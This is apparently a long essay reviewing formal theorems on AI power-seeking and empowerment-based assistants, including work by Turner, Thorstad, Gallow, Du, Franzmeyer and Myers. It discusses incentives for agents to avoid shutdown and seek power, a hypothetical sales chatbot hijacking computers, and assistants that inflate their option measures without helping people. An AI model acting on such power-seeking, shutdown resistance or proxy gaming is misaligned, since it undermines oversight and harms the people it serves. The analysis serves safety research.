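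A commenter on the forum version of Turner's post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* objected that choosing the inputs is itself a modelling decision. An engineer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost and "live happily ever after". Moving away from the ghost would then no longer lead to more options than moving toward it. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding. His procedure is to list the encodings engineers might actually use, pair each with the goals they would probably assign, and apply the theorems to every combination. He thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice.

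This is a good answer for games, since an agent that can't tell one part of the maze from another won't play well, and nobody would build it. It is weaker for a large neural network. Engineers know the network's inputs, but if it has goals, they concern things it represents internally, and no one has a list of those.

### Goals over whole histories

The theorems so far cover goals that assign a reward to each state. A goal can instead assign a value to an entire history. Turner analyzed this case in 2021 and found that the result depends on what information the history includes.

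Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 at each of ten steps, and a screen shows its latest choice. If its first choice is 0, the agent switches itself off. The screen then stays blank, and the nine later choices have no effect. If its first choice is 1, the screen keeps working. Each distinguishable outcome has an independent random value, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest value.

| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Share of goals that favour staying on |
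|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All ten screens | 1 | 512 | 512/513 |
| All ten screens and all ten choices | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the tendency to stay on disappears, although switching off is as final as before. Of the 1,024 possible histories, half begin with 0 and half with 1. Swapping each history that begins with 0 with one that begins with 1 turns any goal that favours staying on into one that favours switching off. Turner compares the best behaviour for such goals to random twitching.

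A small change to the inputs moves the result from the second row to the third. If the screen also logs each choice, including those made after the agent has switched off, the screens alone distinguish all 1,024 histories. The student's unread blog has the same effect.

Real systems fall under different rows. The result of a chess game or the balance of a bank account depends on a state. The last row shouldn't reassure us about chatbots, though it may seem to fit them because people who rate their answers are scoring actions. The figure of 1/2 assumes that the 1,024 values are unrelated, but a rater who dislikes rudeness dislikes it in every conversation. Goals that people actually use have patterns like this, and swapping values between histories destroys them.

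In the same thread, ofer and Turner argued about a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Each state includes everything the chatbot has written, so different messages always lead to different states. Turner held that this environment produces no general tendency to seek power, because nothing in the world can restrict what the chatbot writes. ofer was considering a particular reward, the amount of money the customer pays. If some message could take control of the customer's computer and then of many others, the best policy for that reward might well be to send it. Turner's claim about reward functions in general is compatible with ofer's, but a company's engineers would need to worry about ofer's because it concerns a reward that the company might choose.

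### Near-duplicate options

Counting states causes a similar problem for an assistant that tries to enlarge a person's options, except that the assistant can act to raise the count. Suppose someone can go to the kitchen or the study, and the assistant can either unlock the workshop or fit the kitchen lamp with a dimmer with eight settings. If the modeller records the lamp's brightness, each setting makes the kitchen a different state.

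| | Outcomes | Empowerment | POWER, independent uniform tastes | POWER, if the person ignores the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Workshop unlocked | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Dimmer fitted | 9 | 3.17 bits | 9/10 | 2/3 |

An assistant that maximizes any of the first three quantities will fit the dimmer and leave the workshop locked. The workshop scores higher only in the last column, which uses information about the person's tastes.

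Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of the two.
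3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom looks harmless, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that together they allow only one ranking of menus, by the number of items. By the first axiom, a menu that contains only a train offers the same freedom as one that contains only a blue car. By the third, the two menus remain equal when a red car is added to both, so a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. The problem lies in the third axiom, because a red car adds much less to a blue car than it adds to a train. Pattanaik and Xu recognized this, and Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, quotes them as saying that their framework contains no information about how similar the options are.

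Counting options can be justified under the special assumption that every possible ranking of them is equally likely. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, considers Jill, a graduate who may turn out to prefer teaching to civil engineering or the reverse. While she is unsure, having both careers open is valuable to her. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed measuring a menu's freedom by averaging the value of its best item over all the preferences the person might have. Foster notes that this measure can reduce to counting if the rankings are equally likely.

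POWER is an average of the same kind, and with independent uniform rewards it too depends only on the number of resting states. The independence assumption therefore makes duplicates valuable. It amounts to assuming that whether a person likes a blue car is no evidence about whether they would like a red one.

If one menu contains everything on another and something more, it offers at least as much freedom, whatever people's tastes are and however finely anyone divides the items. Foster points out that this test leaves most pairs of menus unranked. Unlocking the workshop and fitting the dimmer both pass it, but it doesn't help in choosing between them. It also doesn't help an assistant that has to remove one option to add another.

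An assistant that enlarges options has to know something about what people want. It needs to know less than an assistant that infers goals, because it only has to know which differences matter to the person, not which outcome the person prefers. But it can't safely work this out from the person's present preferences. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical degrees, after which he comes to prefer farming. If we rank his situations by whether they include his favourite option, the ban made him less free by his old preferences but not by his new ones. An assistant that used this ranking with present preferences would have no reason to restore an option that the person had given up on.

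Some economists respond by using the preferences that Bob could reasonably have, but they have not agreed on what counts as reasonable. Costella thinks present preferences are enough if they are used instead to judge whether having an option helps a person express what they care about. An option can help even if the person turns it down, since choosing to farm expresses more when one could have been a doctor. She assumes that an option adds this value only if it differs meaningfully from those already available. By this standard, most people would gain little from eight settings on a kitchen lamp, though a photographer might gain a lot.

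### From keeping options open to taking power from people

Even if the description of states is settled and most goals do favour keeping options open, much more is needed to show that AI systems would take control away from people. Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" here. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity requires that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain aims so far that success would have this result. A proof that options are useful for most goals establishes much less. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. And since POWER is only the ability to achieve whatever the agent wants, an agent could seek it to save the whales.

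The best reply is that the case for danger doesn't have to rest on a claim about most goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who says that agents already pursuing problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost anything. The theorems partly support this step, but the claim that AI systems will have problematic objectives needs separate evidence.

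Thorstad finds that evidence weak as well. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described one, but it is poor evidence of how an agent would behave over a long task in which no one asks the question.

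His other objection, which he calls motivational inertness, is about the counting. He imagines an agent in the eight-state environment that values shutdown at 3, the lower and upper states of the left room at 2 each, those of the right room at 1 each, and the remaining three states at 0. This agent shuts itself down. The orbit of its reward function has 1,680 members, and at γ = 1 shutdown is the only best outcome for 321 of them, or 19%. But the agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, so the 19% doesn't affect what it does.

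The figure would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other reward functions. Thorstad doubts that this is generally true. He gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

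Krakovna and Kramar's work on trained agents offers a partial answer. Most people learn what to think about robbery as they grow up, but an agent's training may include nothing like an opportunity to disable its own off switch. The agent could then have ended up with any of the goals that fit its training. Thorstad can still object to their assumption that training picks randomly among these goals, and on this point he seems to be right. Counting the possible goals doesn't show which are probable. That would require studying how training selects among them.

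In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives an agent randomly selected desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices it will tend to favour. He finds that the agent will be biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Drawing on Gallow's work, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent that favours keeping its options open need not try to maximise the chance that they stay open.

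Gallow's third bias matches the result of Turner and colleagues, so the disagreement is about what follows from it. If money and energy make most of the choices in an agent's environment available, a bias toward more choices should make the agent favour getting them. Turner took roughly this position in 2021. He acknowledged that the theorems don't directly show that money or social influence is useful for most goals, but he expected that formal POWER would eventually explain why they are. The bias against chance may also be more worrying than it sounds, because people who can intervene at any moment make an agent's plans less certain. But all of this depends on facts about the particular environment, which Gallow argues can't be derived from rationality and random desires alone.

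Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* warns that the convergence claim often predicts little. The choice between Dreamland and the two rooms is an example, since the answer changes with the number of states inside Dreamland. The answer can't change in this way when one position includes all the options of another. An agent that can enter Dreamland whenever it likes has at least as much POWER, for γ near 1, as an agent already inside, however many states Dreamland contains. A position of nearly absolute power would include all the options of almost every alternative, and Tarsney finds the claim most useful in that case.

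## A simulated person trapped by blocks: assistance without a known goal

Before an assistant can enlarge a person's options, someone has to decide which outcomes count as different. Du and colleagues decided this in advance for two small environments, a grid with heavy blocks and a spacecraft-landing video game. As far as they knew, theirs was the first assistant based on empowerment to succeed with real users.

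### The reward and two ways to estimate it

The assistant learns by trial and error to maximize

R = R_original + c · E(h)

R_original covers anything else the designers want, such as avoiding collisions. E(h) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in their current state h, and c is its weight. The empowerment term does not include a guess about the person's goal.

Each move on the grid has only one possible result, so counting is enough. The assistant simulates 1,000 sequences of moves, counts the different arrangements of person and blocks they end in, and takes the logarithm of that count.

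Counting doesn't work for a spacecraft, because positions vary continuously and almost every simulated run ends somewhere new. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a variance, adapting a sampling method from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). The assistant simulates a few random runs from the present state and measures the variance of their end points. For a swinging pendulum, this proxy has roughly the same shape as true empowerment, with its peak where the pendulum stands upright. But the variance also rises when chance scatters the end points, so a gust of wind can raise the proxy while leaving the pilot with less control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere.

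### The grid

A simulated person walks straight toward a goal square but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant can push a block to any free square next to it. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. The person starts either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

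The rival assistant inferred the goal from the person's steps. Its list of possible goals contained either every square or only two, and in some trials the two-square list did not include the true goal.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
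| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Empowerment, by counting | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, by variance | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 steps in the first row describe only the half of the trials that succeeded. With a short, correct list, goal inference is clearly the better method in the centre, where it always succeeds and takes little more than half as many steps as the empowerment assistant, which spends time clearing paths the person will never use.

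Goal inference fails when the assistant pushes a block onto the true goal. The person walks up to the block and stops, so the assistant learns nothing more and leaves the block where it is. An assistant that maximized empowerment would move it, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. A better model of the person might also help, because standing still beside a block hints that the goal is under it.

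The design also suits the empowerment assistant because the experimenters drew the goals at random from the squares, so counting reachable squares was a good guide. In a house where the person nearly always wants the kitchen, clearing all four sides would waste effort.

### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

In the game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, whose position changes each game. People find it very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot, a learning program that overrides the player's input when it rates that input far worse than its own best action. The copilot isn't given the flags' location, but it has a record of the player's last 20 inputs.

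The experiment compared two copilots. Both earned reward in training for landing at the right place, so both learned with some information about the goal. One also earned a bonus for empowerment, which was estimated from the variance of 10 random runs. The bonus was weighted at c = 0.001.

With simulated pilots, the effect of the bonus depended on the pilot's weakness. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action gained about as much from either copilot (38.4% and 37.3%, against 11.9% alone).

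Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played 25 practice games and 50 games with each copilot. The experimenters varied the order of the copilots to separate the copilot's help from the player's own improvement, and they didn't tell players how the copilots differed. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (standard deviations 7 and 9, p < 0.0001).

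The survey results are weaker. Players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference is not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was in whether the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). In their comments, players said the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control. This is a mixed result for a method meant to increase people's control, even though it roughly doubled their success.

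When the experimenters set c, the weight on the bonus, too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This is partly because player and copilot steer the same craft, so the bonus measures what the pair can do and can rise without the player gaining anything. Landing also lowers the bonus, because a landed craft can no longer move. The bonus worked as a small correction to a reward for landing, but on its own it would have prevented the landing.

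In accepting the paper, NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) listed the simple domains and the noise assumption among its limitations.

### Helping a leader by watching it

An assistant can estimate a person's empowerment only if it knows which actions the person could take and has a simulator to try them out. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They justify their approach with the theorems on power-seeking. If keeping options open is useful for most goals, then a helper that opens options for someone else will probably help them, whatever they want.

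They call the agent that receives help the leader, and they measure its choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states in which the leader might be after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three depend on what the leader tends to do. When outcomes are certain, entropic choice equals effective empowerment.

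In the first test, a leader on a small grid could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do so when it looked far enough ahead and gave later steps enough weight. In the second test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage. A far-sighted helper kept out of the way. A helper that looked only a short way ahead, but gave weight to the leader's choice at later steps, blocked the entrance. A dead end offers few moves, so keeping the leader out preserved its options but also kept it from the apple.

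Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method of Du and colleagues on both tests. With a horizon of 3 steps, it opened the door but blocked the passage. With 1 step, it neither opened the door nor blocked the passage, and with 12 it failed both tests. They suspect that the estimate mixed the leader's options with the helper's own. They were testing a rival method and left most settings fixed, but no horizon they tried gave good behaviour on both tests.

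Larger tests used immediate choice, the measure that takes the least computation. In a foraging game, two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. A helper trained to raise the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers better than helpers penalized whenever the leader was caught. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice gives feedback at every step, while captures are rare. In both games they calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, so these results don't show that a helper could have estimated it by watching the leader.

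Under immediate choice, a human leader who can't decide scores highly, while one who knows exactly what they want scores zero because they always take the same action. A helper could therefore raise the score by making the best option harder to recognize.

### What followed

Later work has shown that the method of Du and colleagues scales badly. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reran the grid with more blocks. The earlier method still did well with two blocks, but with larger numbers, up to ten, it did worse than a helper that moved at random. The replacement method did better but was tested only with simulated people. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) returned to testing with people. It trained a coding assistant on a related objective and compared it with a strong baseline in an 18-person study.

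### A choice between two outcomes, with a chance of slipping

The experiments show that assistants can raise a measure of someone's options and that this often helps. Whether it also gives the person more power depends on the measure. Suppose someone chooses between two final outcomes but has a probability p of getting the other one by mistake.

For empowerment, this is a noisy channel with two signals. Its capacity is 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. At p = 0.1, h is 0.47 bits, so the capacity is 0.53 bits. For POWER with uniform rewards, the better of two outcomes averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3. The person aims for the better one, so at p = 0.1 they get 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.633 on average. The entropic choice values in the table assume that the person picks each outcome half the time.

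| Chance of slipping | Empowerment | POWER | Discrete choice | Entropic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.633 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 0.19 bits | 0.583 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.500 | 2 | 1 bit |

At p = 0.5 the outcome is a coin toss. As in the hall with the rewired doors, counting outcomes doesn't detect the loss of control, and neither would entropic choice or the variance proxy. These measures are safe only in worlds like the grid, where actions reliably have their intended effects.

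Empowerment and POWER both reflect the loss, but empowerment falls by a much larger proportion. Part of the difference comes from where the scales start. A person with no choice still has a POWER of 0.5, because the outcome they are stuck with may happen to suit them. Oberman (2026) objects to POWER for this reason in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, noting that a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER but involves no control. If we count only the part of POWER above 0.5, a 10% chance of slipping reduces the person's POWER by a fifth and their empowerment by almost half.

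The remaining gap arises because empowerment measures how much an observer could learn about the action from the outcome, while POWER measures how well the person does. With a 10% error rate, the observer is often in doubt. But someone who chooses only once and gets what they want nine times out of ten would probably say they had kept most of their control, so POWER seems closer here to the ordinary meaning of "control".

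### Choices made along the way

Turner and colleagues object to empowerment on other grounds. Besides the environment where empowerment changes between odd and even horizons, they give two environments that have equal empowerment at every horizon. The following example works the same way.

A person spends an hour at the library or the gym and then stays permanently at home or in a café. In the first town, the library leads only to the café and the gym only to home. In the second, either place leads to both. In both towns, the person can be in one of two places after any given number of steps, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But someone who likes the library and prefers to end up at home can have both only in the second town. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first town and 0.667 in the second.

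Empowerment gives the wrong result here because it depends only on one later state and ignores the route to it. If it were calculated over whole histories, the first town would score 1 bit (two histories) and the second 2 bits (four histories).

### Options that serve no goal

Even when empowerment covers whole histories, it can be high for a person who can achieve nothing they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) find such cases in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*.

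In one case, the person has three steps, four possible goals and seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. One assistant makes the switches work and blocks the way to every goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and opens the way to every goal. The person can then reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will act like the first one, even though this leaves the person unable to reach any goal.

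If every position of the board has an independent uniform reward, POWER gives the same wrong ranking, as it did with the dimmer on the kitchen lamp. With a long horizon, the 128 positions give a POWER of 128/129, about 0.99, while opening the way to the goals gives only 5/6, about 0.83.

Both measures also assume that the person knows how the controls work. If someone secretly swaps two buttons, empowerment stays the same, because each button still has a distinct effect. Standard POWER also stays the same, because the best policy is now to press the other button. But a person who doesn't know about the swap gets the wrong outcome every time. Measures that use a model of the person's actual behaviour would reflect the loss. This supports Heitzig and Potham's objection that work on empowerment ignores the limits of human rationality.

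### Flexibility and uncertain tastes

An economist's theorem helps to explain when extra options are worth having. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If the person were certain of their tastes, a menu would be worth exactly as much as its best item, and combining two menus would never give something better than the better of the two. Yet people often like the combination more. Kreps studied rankings in which a menu is always at least as good as any part of it and in which a combination may be strictly better. He showed that such a person behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu M takes the form

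V(M) = Σ p(t) · max u(x, t)

Here t is a possible future taste, p(t) is its weight and u(x, t) is the value of item x to someone with that taste. The maximum is over the items in M.

This is the same kind of average as Arrow's measure of freedom and POWER, but in Kreps's theorem the weights represent one person's own ranking of menus, whereas for POWER a modeller supplies them. The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a person will want outcome A with probability 0.9 and outcome B with probability 0.1, and getting the wanted outcome is worth 1. A guarantee of A is worth 0.9 to them, and a free choice between A and B is worth 1. If the choice has a 10% chance of slipping to the other outcome, it is worth 0.9, the same as the guarantee, and with any larger chance they would prefer the guarantee. At 10%, the choice scores higher than the guarantee on both empowerment (0.53 bits against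 0) and uniform POWER (0.633 against 0.5).

Kreps's model also cannot represent someone who wants fewer options, such as a dieter who prefers a menu without dessert. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended it to allow a preference for commitment in some circumstances. The same problem arises for assistants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has far fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant to protect the family's options by preventing them from having the child.

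### When the measures agree

Oberman gives a condition, similar to the test Foster discusses for menus, under which the choice of measure matters little. If the futures a person could bring about in one situation, including random mixtures, contain all those available in another, then any measure that never falls when the set of futures grows will rank the first situation at least as high as the second.

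The slipping example meets this condition. A person with reliable controls can imitate unreliable ones by rolling a die before they act, so neither empowerment nor POWER can be higher with the unreliable controls. Entropic choice can be higher, because it depends on the person's habits. It is 1 bit for someone whose two doors lead to random rooms, and 0.47 bits for someone whose doors work properly but who takes the left one 90% of the time.

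Empowerment and POWER can rank two situations differently when neither set of options contains the other. Oberman's example is a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere. A numerical example compares a choice between two reliable outcomes with a choice among three unreliable ones, where the person gets the outcome they aimed for 85% of the time and otherwise gets one of the other two at random. Empowerment is higher for the reliable pair, by 1 bit to 0.83, while POWER with uniform rewards is higher for the three, by 0.694 to 0.667. Empowerment's ranking better suits someone who hardly ever wants the third outcome, and POWER's better suits someone who wants each outcome equally often.

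Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated how often such disagreements occur. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes per state. In each environment they ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's average chance of reaching each goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The test left out both of the failures described above, because every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were swapped. Agreement still fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew. A real assistant will often face such disagreements, since a block pushed out of one path may end up in another.

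## A simulated cook and a programmer: influence over the future as a training signal

An assistant that estimates everything a person could do has to consider many actions the person would never take. Du and colleagues made this estimate with random simulated runs, and their method failed once the grid held more than a few blocks. An assistant can instead watch what the person does and measure how much those actions change what happens later. Myers and colleagues took this approach with a simulated cook in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Ellis and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, then applied it to programmers.

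### Effective empowerment over time

Effective empowerment measures the same kind of information as empowerment, but it takes the person's behaviour as it is. Myers and colleagues add it up over time and use the total as the assistant's objective:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the person's action in that state, and s⁺ is a later state. The number of steps between the two states is random and averages about ten at γ = 0.9. The discount rate sets both how far ahead the assistant looks for effects and how much weight it gives the person's later actions. Because of the sum, the assistant is rewarded for creating situations in which the person's actions will matter. On the grid with blocks, a version that considered only the present step did far worse.

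*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two measures with a hiker. A hiker who stays on a peak has high empowerment because many trails lead down. To have high effective empowerment, the hiker must actually go down by different trails. An assistant whose target is effective empowerment gets no credit for clearing a trail that nobody takes, so it should waste less effort than the assistant that cleared all four sides of the grid. But it also gets no credit for clearing a trail that the hiker would love and has never noticed.

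### Estimating influence from examples

To calculate E directly, the assistant would need the probability of every later state after every action. Myers and colleagues estimate it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real pairs from false ones. The network learns three representations, each a list of numbers:

- φ encodes the present state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
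- φ′ encodes the same things without the person's action.
- ψ encodes a later state.

In training, the network gets a batch of situations and the later states that really followed them, and it has to match them up. It scores a possible match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The best scores for this task equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is after that situation than in general. When the assistant subtracts the φ′ score from the φ score, the general probability cancels. What remains is

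log [ P(later state | state, person's action) / P(later state | state) ]

and the assistant receives this as its reward.

Suppose a cook turns left or right equally often, and the pot on the chosen side later fills with probability 0.9. Otherwise the other pot fills. Before the cook turns, each pot has a 0.5 probability of filling. If the cook turns left and the left pot fills, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If the right pot fills, the reward is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. The average reward is 0.53 bits, the same as the empowerment of someone who slips a tenth of the time.

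This method needs no simulator or list of goals, but the assistant has to see what the person does, which may be difficult outside a game. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can limit its own observations might find ways to raise the estimate without helping anyone. As with the secretly swapped buttons, the reward is just as high if the cook always gets the wrong pot. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal has this problem.

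### The cook

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. Myers and colleagues paired their assistant with a program trained by imitation to play the human cook, and no real people took part.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
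| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new assistant scored between 21% and 40% more than one that moved at random. The comparison with reward inference is less informative than it looks, because the version of that assistant tested here did no better than the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, and a better version might have done well.

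In Coordination Ring, the empowerment assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to it. A second pot was nearly full, and filling that one would presumably have produced a soup sooner. The assistant waited because this gave the cook's choice of pot more effect. An experienced cook would probably appreciate this, but a beginner might prefer to get the soup sooner.

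### From influence to reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between influence and what the person wants. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for γ close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is about 2.718 and J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over many possible reward functions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Rearranged, the person's average reward is at least (e/β)·√E. An assistant that raises E therefore raises a guaranteed minimum. As far as they know, this was the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward.

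The theorem assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over the states, so no state is more likely to be valuable than another. It also assumes that every state has some chance of being reached and that the person is noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). At β = 0 they act at random. If one of two actions is worth 0.5 more than the other, they choose it 73% of the time at β = 2 and 99% of the time at β = 10.

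The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. When γ is close to 1, the later state is so far away that a single action hardly affects it directly. The action can still be informative about it, because it gives away the person's goal, and the goal shapes everything they do afterwards. Influence over the distant future is therefore at most the information that actions carry about the goal.
2. A noisy person's actions give away only so much. If the values of the actions lie between 0 and 1, this information is at most (β/e)².
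3. To give away a goal, the person has to favour actions that serve it, and this earns reward. The limit therefore shrinks with the square of the reward.

As written, the guarantee gets weaker as β grows. Suppose E is 1.39, the information needed to tell four equally likely goals apart (the proof uses natural logarithms, and ln 4 is 1.39). The guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward is then 0.32 at β = 10 but only 0.03 at β = 100, even though a person with the higher β makes fewer mistakes and ought to do better. This weakness comes from the method of proof.

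Another difficulty is that a long horizon makes a person's actions less informative. To keep the total reward below 1, the theorem scales each step's reward by 1 − γ, so a single step matters less as γ rises. Take someone with β = 10 who can move freely between a room with reward 1 and a room with reward 0. They pick the better room 92% of the time at γ = 0.5, 71% at γ = 0.9 and 52% at γ = 0.99. Near the limit where the theorem applies, this person chooses almost at random, so their actions reveal almost nothing and the guaranteed minimum is close to zero.

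The proof also uses the reachability assumption to conclude that the distant future does not depend on where the person is now. That assumption excludes the six-state house, where someone who enters the kitchen stays there. The theorem doesn't cover irreversible choices, where keeping options open matters most.

Even where it holds, the theorem is about an average over goals. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, and one assistant makes three of them certain and the fourth impossible, while another makes only the fourth possible. The average chances of success are 0.75 and 0.25, but a person who wants the fourth goal gets nothing from the first assistant. Measuring effective empowerment for that person alone can't correct this because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, someone who pursues a known goal without any randomness generates no information, however much their actions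 achieve. The measure is above zero only if there is a variety of goals or some noise.

Ji and colleagues, who include Myers, have since proved a cleaner bound for an agent acting alone, without β or a limit in γ. The agent has a set of learned behaviours, finds out the reward, and picks the best behaviour for it. With suitably scaled rewards, the result it achieves is on average at least about half the information (in natural units) that the choice of behaviour carries about the future. The bound still requires goals spread evenly over a finite number of states. If goals favour some states, influence can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero. The same happens in continuous spaces, where an agent may be able to reach a huge number of distinguishable points all within a millimetre of each other. A higher minimum also doesn't guarantee a better result, and Ji and colleagues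 give an example of two states where the one with more influence has the worse result.

### Commitments

All these results count having less influence as worse. The objective of Myers and colleagues can therefore conflict quite sharply with the wishes of the family that has fewer holiday destinations after having a child.

Suppose a childless family chooses each year among eight destinations, all equally often, which gives 3 bits a year. With a child, it chooses between two, which gives 1 bit. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the change starts next year, having a child lowers the total by 18 bits. Deciding whether to have a child also has a large effect on the future, so the decision itself adds to the score, but by at most 1 bit, and only once. If the family is equally likely to decide either way, an assistant that leaves the decision alone gains 1 bit and loses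 9 on average, so it scores 8 bits lower than one that prevents the child.

A more detailed model could reverse the result. If the states recorded everything that parents do with their children, parenthood might add more bits than it removes, and the assistant would have reason to encourage it. That would be no better, because the family's decision should not depend on how much detail the model includes about family life.

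People also make some commitments because they close options. A smoker who gives in every other day has a full bit of influence over each day, so an assistant that hid the cigarettes at the smoker's request would lower its own score. Promises are even harder for a measure of options to handle, because they are valuable to someone else who can now rely on them, even when the person promising faces no temptation. Effective empowerment can handle one kind of promise, the kind a person would never break anyway. Making it impossible to break doesn't reduce that person's effective empowerment, because an unused option carries no information.

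A designer could count only the options that the assistant's own actions remove. The assistant would then have no reason to obstruct the family. It would still have no reason to help the smoker, and might refuse, because hiding the cigarettes removes an option. The assistant can distinguish that request from an ordinary loss of options only if it knows what the smoker wants, and this approach was meant to avoid having to infer that.

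### The programmer

A simpler way for a coding assistant to leave decisions to the user is to stop writing. Ellis and colleagues say that coding assistants often write too much, so users accept a long block and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong guess. Their assistant, Empower, learns to write only what is predictable.

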